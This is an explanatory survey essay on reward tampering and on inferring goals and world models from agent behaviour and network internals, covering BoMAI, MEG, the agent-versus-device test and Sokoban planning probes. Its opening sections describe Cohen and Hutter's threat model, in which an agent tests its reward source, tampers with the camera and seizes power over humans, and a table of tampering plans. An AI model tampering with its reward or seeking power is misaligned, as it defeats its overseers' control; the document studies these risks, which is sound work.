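$$\frac{P(\text{camera} \mid D)}{P(\text{box} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{camera})}{P(D \mid \text{box})}$$

The camera has always seen the number on the box, so the data are equally probable under both hypotheses and the last factor is 1. Collecting more data in this way does not change the ratio.

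The agent can distinguish between the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the agent still receives a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. The camera hypothesis can't fail such a test, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

An agent may have reason to run this test even if it considers the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 1%, normally receives a reward of 0.4 per step, and would lose ten steps of reward, or 4 in total, while setting up the paper. If the hypothesis is true, the agent then receives an extra 0.6 per step, so the expected gain is 0.006 for each remaining step. The total expected gain exceeds the loss if more than about 670 steps remain, so an agent that plans only 100 steps ahead would not run the test.

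In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would cause everyone's death. In plain words, they are roughly these:

- The agent is good enough at forming hypotheses to think of both explanations of its reward.
- It recognises when a test is worth its cost, and acts on that.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
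- It can test the explanations without risking much reward.
- It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward permanently.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

The argument also assumes that the agent plans over the long term and can affect the feedback it receives. The last two assumptions concern the scale of the harm. An agent that met only the first four might still cover the camera. Cohen and Hutter think a very powerful agent would go further, because it could always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer.

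The main disagreement with Turner is over whether an agent treats reward as evidence about what its goal is. AIXI does something close to this, since it looks for whatever will produce reward. In Turner's account, reward changes the agent's goals but isn't evidence to the agent about what they ought to be. A participant in the discussion of Cohen's essay gave the example of a monk who realises that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation, but who may still refuse it because it would replace the things he now cares about. One reply was that the agent's deeper motive doesn't matter. If a game-playing agent revises its idea of success to match the reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimising reward in practice. That seems right, but it depends on the kind of revision that Turner doubts will happen.

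DreamerV3 doesn't fit the argument well, because it has a single reward model rather than a weighted list of hypotheses, and its training doesn't reward it for testing which of two explanations is right. But an accident could provide the same evidence as a test. If a Dreamer-style litter robot once bumped into its button, its reward model could learn that pressing the button brings reward. The agent could then practise pressing it in thousands of imagined rollouts. A model-free agent would need more real presses or repeated replay of the first one. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do, which makes sense for a world-model agent too. But on his account, being able to predict this protects an agent only if it already cares about something other than reward.

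### Removing the incentive

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a variant of AIXI, called BoMAI, that should have no incentive to influence the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode and sets its remaining rewards to zero. BoMAI maximises reward only for the current episode, so nothing that happens outside the room after the door opens can affect that reward. It could still have an incentive to mislead the operator in the room.

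They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less. With a further assumption, it also learns that events outside have no effect on its reward. But like AIXI, it would need far more computation than any real machine can provide. In his talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists short planning horizons, pessimism and imitating humans among several possible solutions. All of them appear to make a system less capable, so he expects developers would need international coordination to avoid a race in which nobody uses them.

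In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose changing how the agent scores its plans. Under their principle, current-RF optimisation, the agent uses its present reward function to judge an imagined future, even one in which that function changes. Suppose the litter robot's reward function gives 1 for every step on which the room looks tidy on camera. By cleaning, the robot can keep the room tidy for 60 of the next 100 steps.

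| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Score under its present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrite the reward function to give 1 at every step | 100 | 0 |
| Put a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera | 100 | 100 |

A robot that maximises the reward it will receive prefers rewriting its reward function or tampering with its camera's input to doing its task. Current-RF optimisation removes only the incentive to rewrite the function. The paper behind the proposal therefore treats tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems, and combines two design principles to remove the incentive for both.

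PlaNet and DreamerV3 also score imagined futures with their current reward models, but this gives limited protection against tampering because those models are trained to predict whatever reward the agent receives. Once tampering has produced reward in the data, a more accurate reward model will score tampering more highly. Dreamer 4's reward model stays fixed while the policy learns, so later tampering couldn't change it, but any mistake it had learned from the recordings would also remain.

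## Can a goal be inferred from behaviour alone?

PlaNet's code shows which part of the agent ranks outcomes. Someone who can only watch an agent has to infer its goal from its actions, and many goals may lead to the same actions.

The standard method for inferring a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a policy or a record of actions and looks for a reward function that explains it. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally apart from random mistakes. One common version assumes that the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its return, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, several reward functions may favour the same actions in one environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*,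 note that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify the goal, but only if the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated talk of goals as a way to predict behaviour. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what serves its desires. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two in *Agents and Devices*. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so physics is more useful for the stone. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy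 network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, plays Go well even without search, and "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights.

### One policy, many planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer if the agent may be irrational in ways that nobody knows beforehand. They describe the agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits the policy π if

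$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every state, so that watching it for longer can't help, every reward function fits its behaviour. This is because one possible planner (a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy) ignores the reward and always outputs the agent's actual policy. For example, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the wall may be pursuing the wall competently, or pursuing the coin with a planner that always runs right.

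Suppose a canteen offers Anna an apple or a slice of cake every day, and she always takes the cake. All five pairs in this table predict her choice.

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for cake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and takes the cake | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 |
| Aims for the highest reward but gives in to sweet food | 1 | 0 |
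| Reverses the sign of every reward, then does the same as the planner above | −1 | 0 |

The pairs in the top three rows are called degenerate because anyone can construct them mechanically for any policy. The reward in the second row is constructed from a policy and gives 1 for whatever the agent does. The fourth row is how a friend might describe Anna if she keeps saying she wants to eat better.

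The choice of pair matters to anyone who wants to help her. Under the first row, it makes no difference what she eats; under the second, she should have cake; and under the third and fourth, she should have the apple. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever an assistant in this position does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

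### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

We might hope to rule out the strange pairs by preferring the shortest description. But a short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If *K* is the length of the shortest program, then

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1 \qquad K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2$$

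and therefore

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits. The constants are small in any reasonable programming language, so no other pair can be much shorter than the degenerate ones. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible pair from its reversed version, as in the last two rows of Anna's table, because the reversal adds only a couple of minus signs.

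Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair has a much longer description than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include every effect of this kind, while the degenerate pairs treat all choices alike. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and even depend on the order in which questions are asked. The policy doesn't seem to determine which judgements are right, so the description would have to include them as extra information.

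### Could simplicity be enough after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the degenerate pairs are about as short as the policy but disputes the conjecture. He argues that showing the sensible pair is complicated isn't enough, because the policy is complicated too. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour might be to specify what they want and how they plan. The sensible pair would then be as short as the policy, and a degenerate pair would have to contain the sensible one.

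The agent that solved 50 mazes in an earlier example shows how this could happen. If we already have the maps, the shortest description of its moves is the exit and a planner, at 1,009 bits. A reward that gives 1 for each of those moves requires a program that generates them, and the shortest such program is again the exit and the planner. If building the reward from that program takes another 20 bits, the degenerate pair comes to 1,029 bits, so the sensible pair is shorter.

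One objection is that many pairs are about as short as the sensible one, so it would be a coincidence if the sensible pair were the shortest. Kokotajlo replies that most of these rivals are the sensible pair with a twist added, so a search for the shortest program would find the version without the twist. Any theory in physics also has twisted versions, and simplicity is still useful there.

Stuart Armstrong objects that a sensible pair provides more than the policy, because it also identifies which of a person's choices are mistakes. He compares this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first. Kokotajlo answers that a description can yield extra information without being any longer. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe together also determine what would have happened in other circumstances,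 but they may still be the shortest description of what did happen. The answer therefore depends on whether the judgements about mistakes follow from the shortest description of a person's behaviour, which nobody has settled.

Armstrong also thinks the comparison with physics fails, because physicists want to predict events and can use better data to show that a theory is wrong. In his problem the observer already knows the whole policy, so no further observation could favour one pair over another. He agrees that a couple of bits would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other strange pairs would remain, and excluding them all would amount to specifying the right pair by hand.

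Kokotajlo's reply seems strong against the conjecture, and stronger for a trained maze-solver than for a person, but it is weaker against the reversed pair. If each extra bit halves a description's probability, a description that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. However, that lead depends on the language in which the descriptions are written. Control engineers often minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and in a language built for them the reversed pair could be shorter. Choosing the wrong pair does no harm as long as we use the planner and the reward together to predict behaviour, but it matters when someone gives the reward alone to another agent to maximise.

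Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a plausible mistake. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The measures below also depend on such assumptions, but they gauge how well *any* goal explains the behaviour.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to actions, while an *agent* acts, more or less reliably, to achieve one of several goals. The observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. After inputs *x* and actions *y*, Bayes' rule gives

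$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the actions averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is their probability averaged over all the devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moved through a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could choose its next move using only its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows 4<sup>24</sup> rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent knew the map and took the best move towards its balloon, except when it made mistakes, which it did at an unknown rate.

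Suppose the triangle is already moving right when we start watching, takes ten more steps along an empty corridor, and reaches the red balloon. The other balloons are behind it. If every mistake rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of ten correct moves in a row is 1/11. The red balloon had a one in four chance of being the goal, so *M<sub>g</sub>* is about 1/44. For a device, which faces the same situation ten times, averaging over everything it might do there gives these moves a probability of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%.

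Now suppose the corridor continues, but after five steps the triangle turns up a side passage and reaches the balloon there after five more. The probability that an agent would take this path is still 1/44. The device would have to turn in a situation where it had gone straight on five times before, so the probability that it would take this path falls to 1/17,640. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises to 99.8%.

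The recorded paths gave these results:

| Behaviour | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | almost 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Went straight to a balloon | 99.9% |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | over 99.99% |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | almost 100% |

The last result depends on letting agents change their goals. Without that option, the device explained the path better. The slow route to a balloon also shows that behaviour can be far from optimal and still be strong evidence of a goal.

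These probabilities depend on which goals and devices are on the observer's lists. A device that remembered the route would explain the side passage easily, and an agent with a goal that isn't on the list could look like a device. If the list of devices is widened to all programs, some of them will contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, so the distinction nearly disappears. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the devices' computing time. But the agents' planning time isn't counted, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on long goals to compensate. Under this approach, whether DreamerV3's policy counts as an agent would depend partly on how we penalise computation.

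### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a utility function *U* than by guessing at random.

The assumption has to say how a system with this utility function would act, even if it isn't very good at achieving it. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random policy that reaches it, so that it assumes as little as possible about the system. These policies have the form

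$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}$$

where *Q*<sub>β</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the value of an action, including a bonus for keeping later actions random. With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and a large β means that the system nearly always takes the best action. The score uses the β that gives the best predictions:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

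Here |*A*| is the number of available actions. If we don't know the utility function, we take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

For example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has −1. The best prediction gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

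A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β may be negative. MEG therefore measures how strongly behaviour depends on an outcome but does not distinguish a reward from its negative, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where an agent must pass a cliff in the wind. Policies with more random actions scored lower, as expected. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, the score of optimal policies with respect to the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, because many policies succeed. When they instead used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than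 the one rewarded predicted its behaviour better.

The MEG score depends on which outcomes we consider. If we allow utility functions over an agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that we can construct a reward to fit any policy. Leaving out the outcome that matters can make the score too low. The score also applies only to the situations in which we measure it. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end wall always appear together, so a utility function for reaching the coin gives the same score as one for reaching the wall.

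MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if actions affect an outcome *T* only through an earlier outcome *S*, the system is at least as goal-directed towards *S* as towards *T*. So if the litter robot can affect its reward only through the state of the room, its score for the state of the room will be at least as high as its score for reward, even if its only goal is reward.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a ratio that doesn't require a particular goal:

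$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{nearly optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{chosen at random})}$$

They trained a classifier to estimate such ratios from 10,000 small random environments. Its most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. An agent whose goal is to stay where it is might therefore get a low score. The method avoids searching for the goal, but it requires a convincing account of which goals are typical.

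### Lack of ability or lack of effort?

An agent that fails at a task may lack the goal or the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

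In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a random error. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a single block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm and the model reaches 16.5 cm, the model's score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses its measurements as well as the simulated builder does.

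In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Most weren't fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, though they did well when it was the whole task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the scores measure something real.

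This approach requires a known goal and a task that divides into separate abilities. A low score doesn't show whether the model pursues another goal or none. Arghal and colleagues found a possible second goal when they had a language model move through grids to a target. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the target in every run. In a version with no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This looks like a weak preference for keys, but the same moves would also fit a model that assumed a key must have a use.

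### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Those explanations of the key attribute different beliefs to the agent. Even if we know the agent's reward and planner, not knowing its beliefs limits how well we can predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much this limits predictions of what an agent will do after its environment changes. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under its world model, and that this model is right about the effects of each action in the training environment.

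In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have blood pressure at level 1. At this level, B helps both types and A helps only one of them. The AI will now treat patients of all five types who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. The training data don't show how the other three types respond at this level, so the AI may believe anything about how they would respond.

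In one model that fits the data, B would help 80% of all patients and A would help 20%. In another, B would help 40% and A would help 80%. We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose. We do know that B helps between 40% and 100% of patients and A between 20% and 80%, so the AI's estimate of B's advantage must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points.

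In this simple case, where the agent sees no other information before it acts, an observer can rule out action *d*\* if another action *d* is better even in the worst case:

$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

*Y* = 1 means success, and *z* is the condition that the change imposes on everyone. The left side assumes that *d* fails wherever the training data don't show the outcome, and the right side assumes that *d*\* succeeds there. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 in training, and the level-1 patients helped by B made up 80% of all patients while those helped by A made up 40%, then B would help at least 80% and A at most 50%, so we could be sure that the AI won't choose A.

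Bellot and colleagues prove that no observer can improve on this condition without further information. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any action from the agent's past behaviour.

The limits are wider if we don't know the agent's utility function either. Suppose the agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured result in at least 90% of the cases where a treatment works. B's possible advantage then runs from −64 to +82 points. If we don't know how the agent's idea of health relates to the measured result, the range is −100 to +100, so we can't rule out any value from the data.

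### What an explicit model adds

Many of these problems become easier if the designer can inspect a world model and a reward model. The medical AI's beliefs were hidden, but a designer could query a world model for its prediction for each treatment when blood pressure is at level 1. The agent would use these predictions in planning, whether or not they are right.

PlaNet also removes most of Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because its planner is code written to search for high predicted reward. Even if the planner weren't known, a designer could study it by changing the reward model's output. Suppose Anna were a robot of this kind, with stored rewards of 0 for the apple and 1 for the cake. If we raised the apple's reward to 2, a planner that maximises reward would switch to the apple, and one that ignores reward would still take the cake. A robot that took the cake because it minimises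 its stored reward would switch if we lowered the apple's reward far enough. Someone who only watches behaviour can't run this test, because the reward is then part of their explanation and not a component they can change.

In this test, DreamerV3's finished policy would look like the planner that ignores its reward, because it acts without using the reward model. Even after we inspect the reward model, many combinations of planner and reward could therefore still explain the policy, which is a single network.

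Even PlaNet's goal remains somewhat ambiguous. We could check what reward its reward model predicts for a coin in the middle of a level, but we can't check every state, and we might not think of the one that matters. The test may not even give a clear answer if the latent state doesn't distinguish the coin from the wall.

A model-free policy has no separate world model to examine. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has a world model encoded in its policy, but does not prove that the agent uses this model to plan.

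## Can goals and world models be found inside the network?

Someone who can examine the inside of a policy network has more evidence than its behaviour alone. No part of the network is labelled "goal" or "world model", but training may have produced something that works like either.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu separates two senses of "goal-directed". An agent is goal-directed in its *behaviour* if a goal predicts its actions better than other explanations do. It is goal-directed in its *mechanism* if we can divide its insides into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The minimax player of noughts and crosses is goal-directed in both senses. The table player makes the same moves in the ordinary game but has no such parts.

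Xu compares this to finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which can be exponentially larger. For example, to check whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string of zeros and ones is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. The shortest description of the larger machine's behaviour is therefore nondeterministic, although the machine itself is deterministic. In the same way, "it wants to win" could be the shortest description of the behaviour of a network that contains no search.

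Xu conjectures that when goals are complicated enough and environments diverse enough, an agent that tends to achieve its goal would contain explicit optimisation. It would also represent the goal explicitly if the goal came from a narrow range of likely ones. A goal that carries over well to new situations would consist of high-level concepts. Xu leaves open how much "cached optimization" a collection of simple rules can hold, and the same question is open for DreamerV3's policy.

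Adam Shimi objected to one of Xu's examples, a maze-solver that might run a search or might follow a good set of rules. He pointed out that the two would behave alike only in the mazes used for training or testing. If they behaved alike in every maze, he would consider the internal difference irrelevant. On this view, the main reason to look inside a network is to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

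### A theorem about hidden world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove part of the link between behaviour and mechanism by working out how capable an agent must be before its policy has to encode a world model.

The analysis assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. It is given a goal and chooses each action without randomness, based on the goal and everything that has happened so far.

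A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, or regret bound.

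The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.075 if δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but a depth of 1,001 still limits the error to 0.071. An agent can therefore be quite bad at long goals and still have to encode an accurate model.

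### How to extract the model

The proof works by making the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time, and we want to learn this probability from the agent's choices alone. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with action A and have the hatch open at most *k* times in ten pulls, or start with action B and have it open more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the hatch opens, so its first action shows which outcome it is betting on.

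We then raise *k* from zero until the agent switches from B to A. The hatch has a 35% chance of opening at most six times, so a perfect agent still starts with B when *k* is 6. It has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent starts with A when *k* is 7. Switching at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7.

An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose the worse bet as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. It could switch anywhere between *k* = 6 and *k* = 8, so our estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8. More pulls narrow the range but require a deeper goal, and ten pulls already need a depth of 21. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at bets of this kind, not at every goal of the same depth.

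The formula gives no useful limit for goals of depth one. A second theorem shows that no other proof could give one, at least for goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. For such a goal, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If pulling the lever sometimes opens the hatch and nothing else ever does, the best agent pulls the lever whether it works 10% or 90% of the time, so an observer can't learn the probability from the agent's policy.

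Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as does the theorem's upper limit on the error.

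### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem allows large relative errors for rare events. An agent with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate may have learned almost nothing about a transition with a probability of 0.001. The proof also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, such as a robot with a camera or a Minecraft player.

The extraction algorithm needs an agent whose goal we can set. DreamerV3's policy learns from one reward at a time and doesn't take a list of sub-goals as input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The algorithm also can't find an unknown goal, because it uses known goals to infer the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring the goal from a known environment.

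It could, however, help with unknown beliefs. If an agent performs well according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong, the same algorithm recovers that model instead of the real transition probabilities. If the medical AI with unknown beliefs about blood pressure could accept such goals, we could ask it to bet on the treatments.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. For example, if an open door and a lit lamp always appear together, an agent can plan well for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if someone might change the wiring.

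### Branwen's win button

At the opposite extreme, Gwern Branwen describes an agent playing a version of the board game Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. An agent that is optimal at winning presses the button and never needs to learn anything about Othello. The model it needs can be far smaller than its environment, which is the limiting case of value equivalence.

Branwen thinks something similar happens in practice. Networks that learn to play Othello well seem to represent the board less fully than networks that learn to predict legal moves. Chess endgame tables are another example. They give perfect moves for positions with few pieces but contain no trace of whatever model their makers used to compute them.

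Turner doubted that an argument about perfectly optimal agents applies to real networks, whose training usually stops long before they are optimal. He added that two networks can follow the same optimal policy while one uses a world model and the other uses simple rules. Branwen agreed that most agents outside simple problems will probably keep much of what they know. He expects the loss of knowledge to be greatest when developers train a small, fast network to imitate a large one. A safety method that relies on the large network's knowledge of the world might fail on the small one.

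The button agent is consistent with the theorem because it has only one goal, while the theorem concerns agents with many. The button agent would fail if we asked it to capture two corners and then lose by four discs. An agent that could carry out any such request would need a model of how moves turn discs over, even if it had a button.

DreamerV3 falls somewhere in between. It has a single reward, but its world model also has to reconstruct what the agent sees, so the model keeps details that don't affect the reward. It learns these details only for situations the agent has experienced. Once DreamerV3 had learned to press the button on every first move, it would gather little new data about the rest of the game.

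A varied environment can also force an agent with a single reward to learn general facts. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The task is always the same but the layout changes, so it helps the network to learn how boxes move.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) looks for plans in a network that learned Sokoban without an explicit world model. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Networks of this type play better when they have extra time to compute, and they have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. This behaviour suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned rules might also produce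 it.

The researchers began with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes received only the network's 32 numbers for that square, but they did far better than probes that received the board itself. The network evidently stores the agent's future moves square by square.

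The researchers then watched how these stored moves changed. Often several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first marked a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the stored plan predicted its later moves more accurately.

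Finally, they changed the plan. If *g* stands for the numbers at a square and *w<sub>k</sub>* for the weights that the probe uses to recognise direction *k*, then

$$g' = g + w_k$$

makes the network represent direction *k* at that square. The researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, then checked whether the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

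| Layer changed | Agent took the long route | With random weights | Box took the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random weights, but on average they were much worse. This experiment is better evidence of planning than the probes are, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since most of it is selected examples.

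The way the plans emerged during training also fits this account. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. At the points where the probes could read its plans better, the network also solved more additional levels when given time to think. They also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

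### How the network builds a path

In a second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights themselves in another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold future paths. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

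In one test, erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so their larger number does not fully explain the difference. In another test, changing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of cases.

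The network builds a path through connections between neighbouring squares. Suppose a box stands a few squares to the left of its target in an empty corridor. The network activates a "right" channel near the box, and a connection passes this activity to the next square on the right. Another connection extends a path leftward from the target until the two paths meet. Pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right, so these connections encode part of a transition model. Nobody programmed this model or trained the network to predict the next state.

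Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the path and erases it so that another route can form. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers used their understanding of this process to extend it to larger boards. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the path-building connections by 1.4.

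The main analysis covers a single network, though four others with different random starting points had the same kinds of connections.

### Does the Sokoban network have a goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues believe that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, when there were no known examples. Taufeeque and colleagues base their claim on the planning process and on something like a value function in the path channels. Targets produce positive activity there and obstacles produce negative activity, and the network tends to select paths with more positive activity.

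The network's learned goal does not quite match its training reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so longer paths should be worth less, but activity in the path channels does not fall with path length. The network usually picks the shorter path because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and that path then suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

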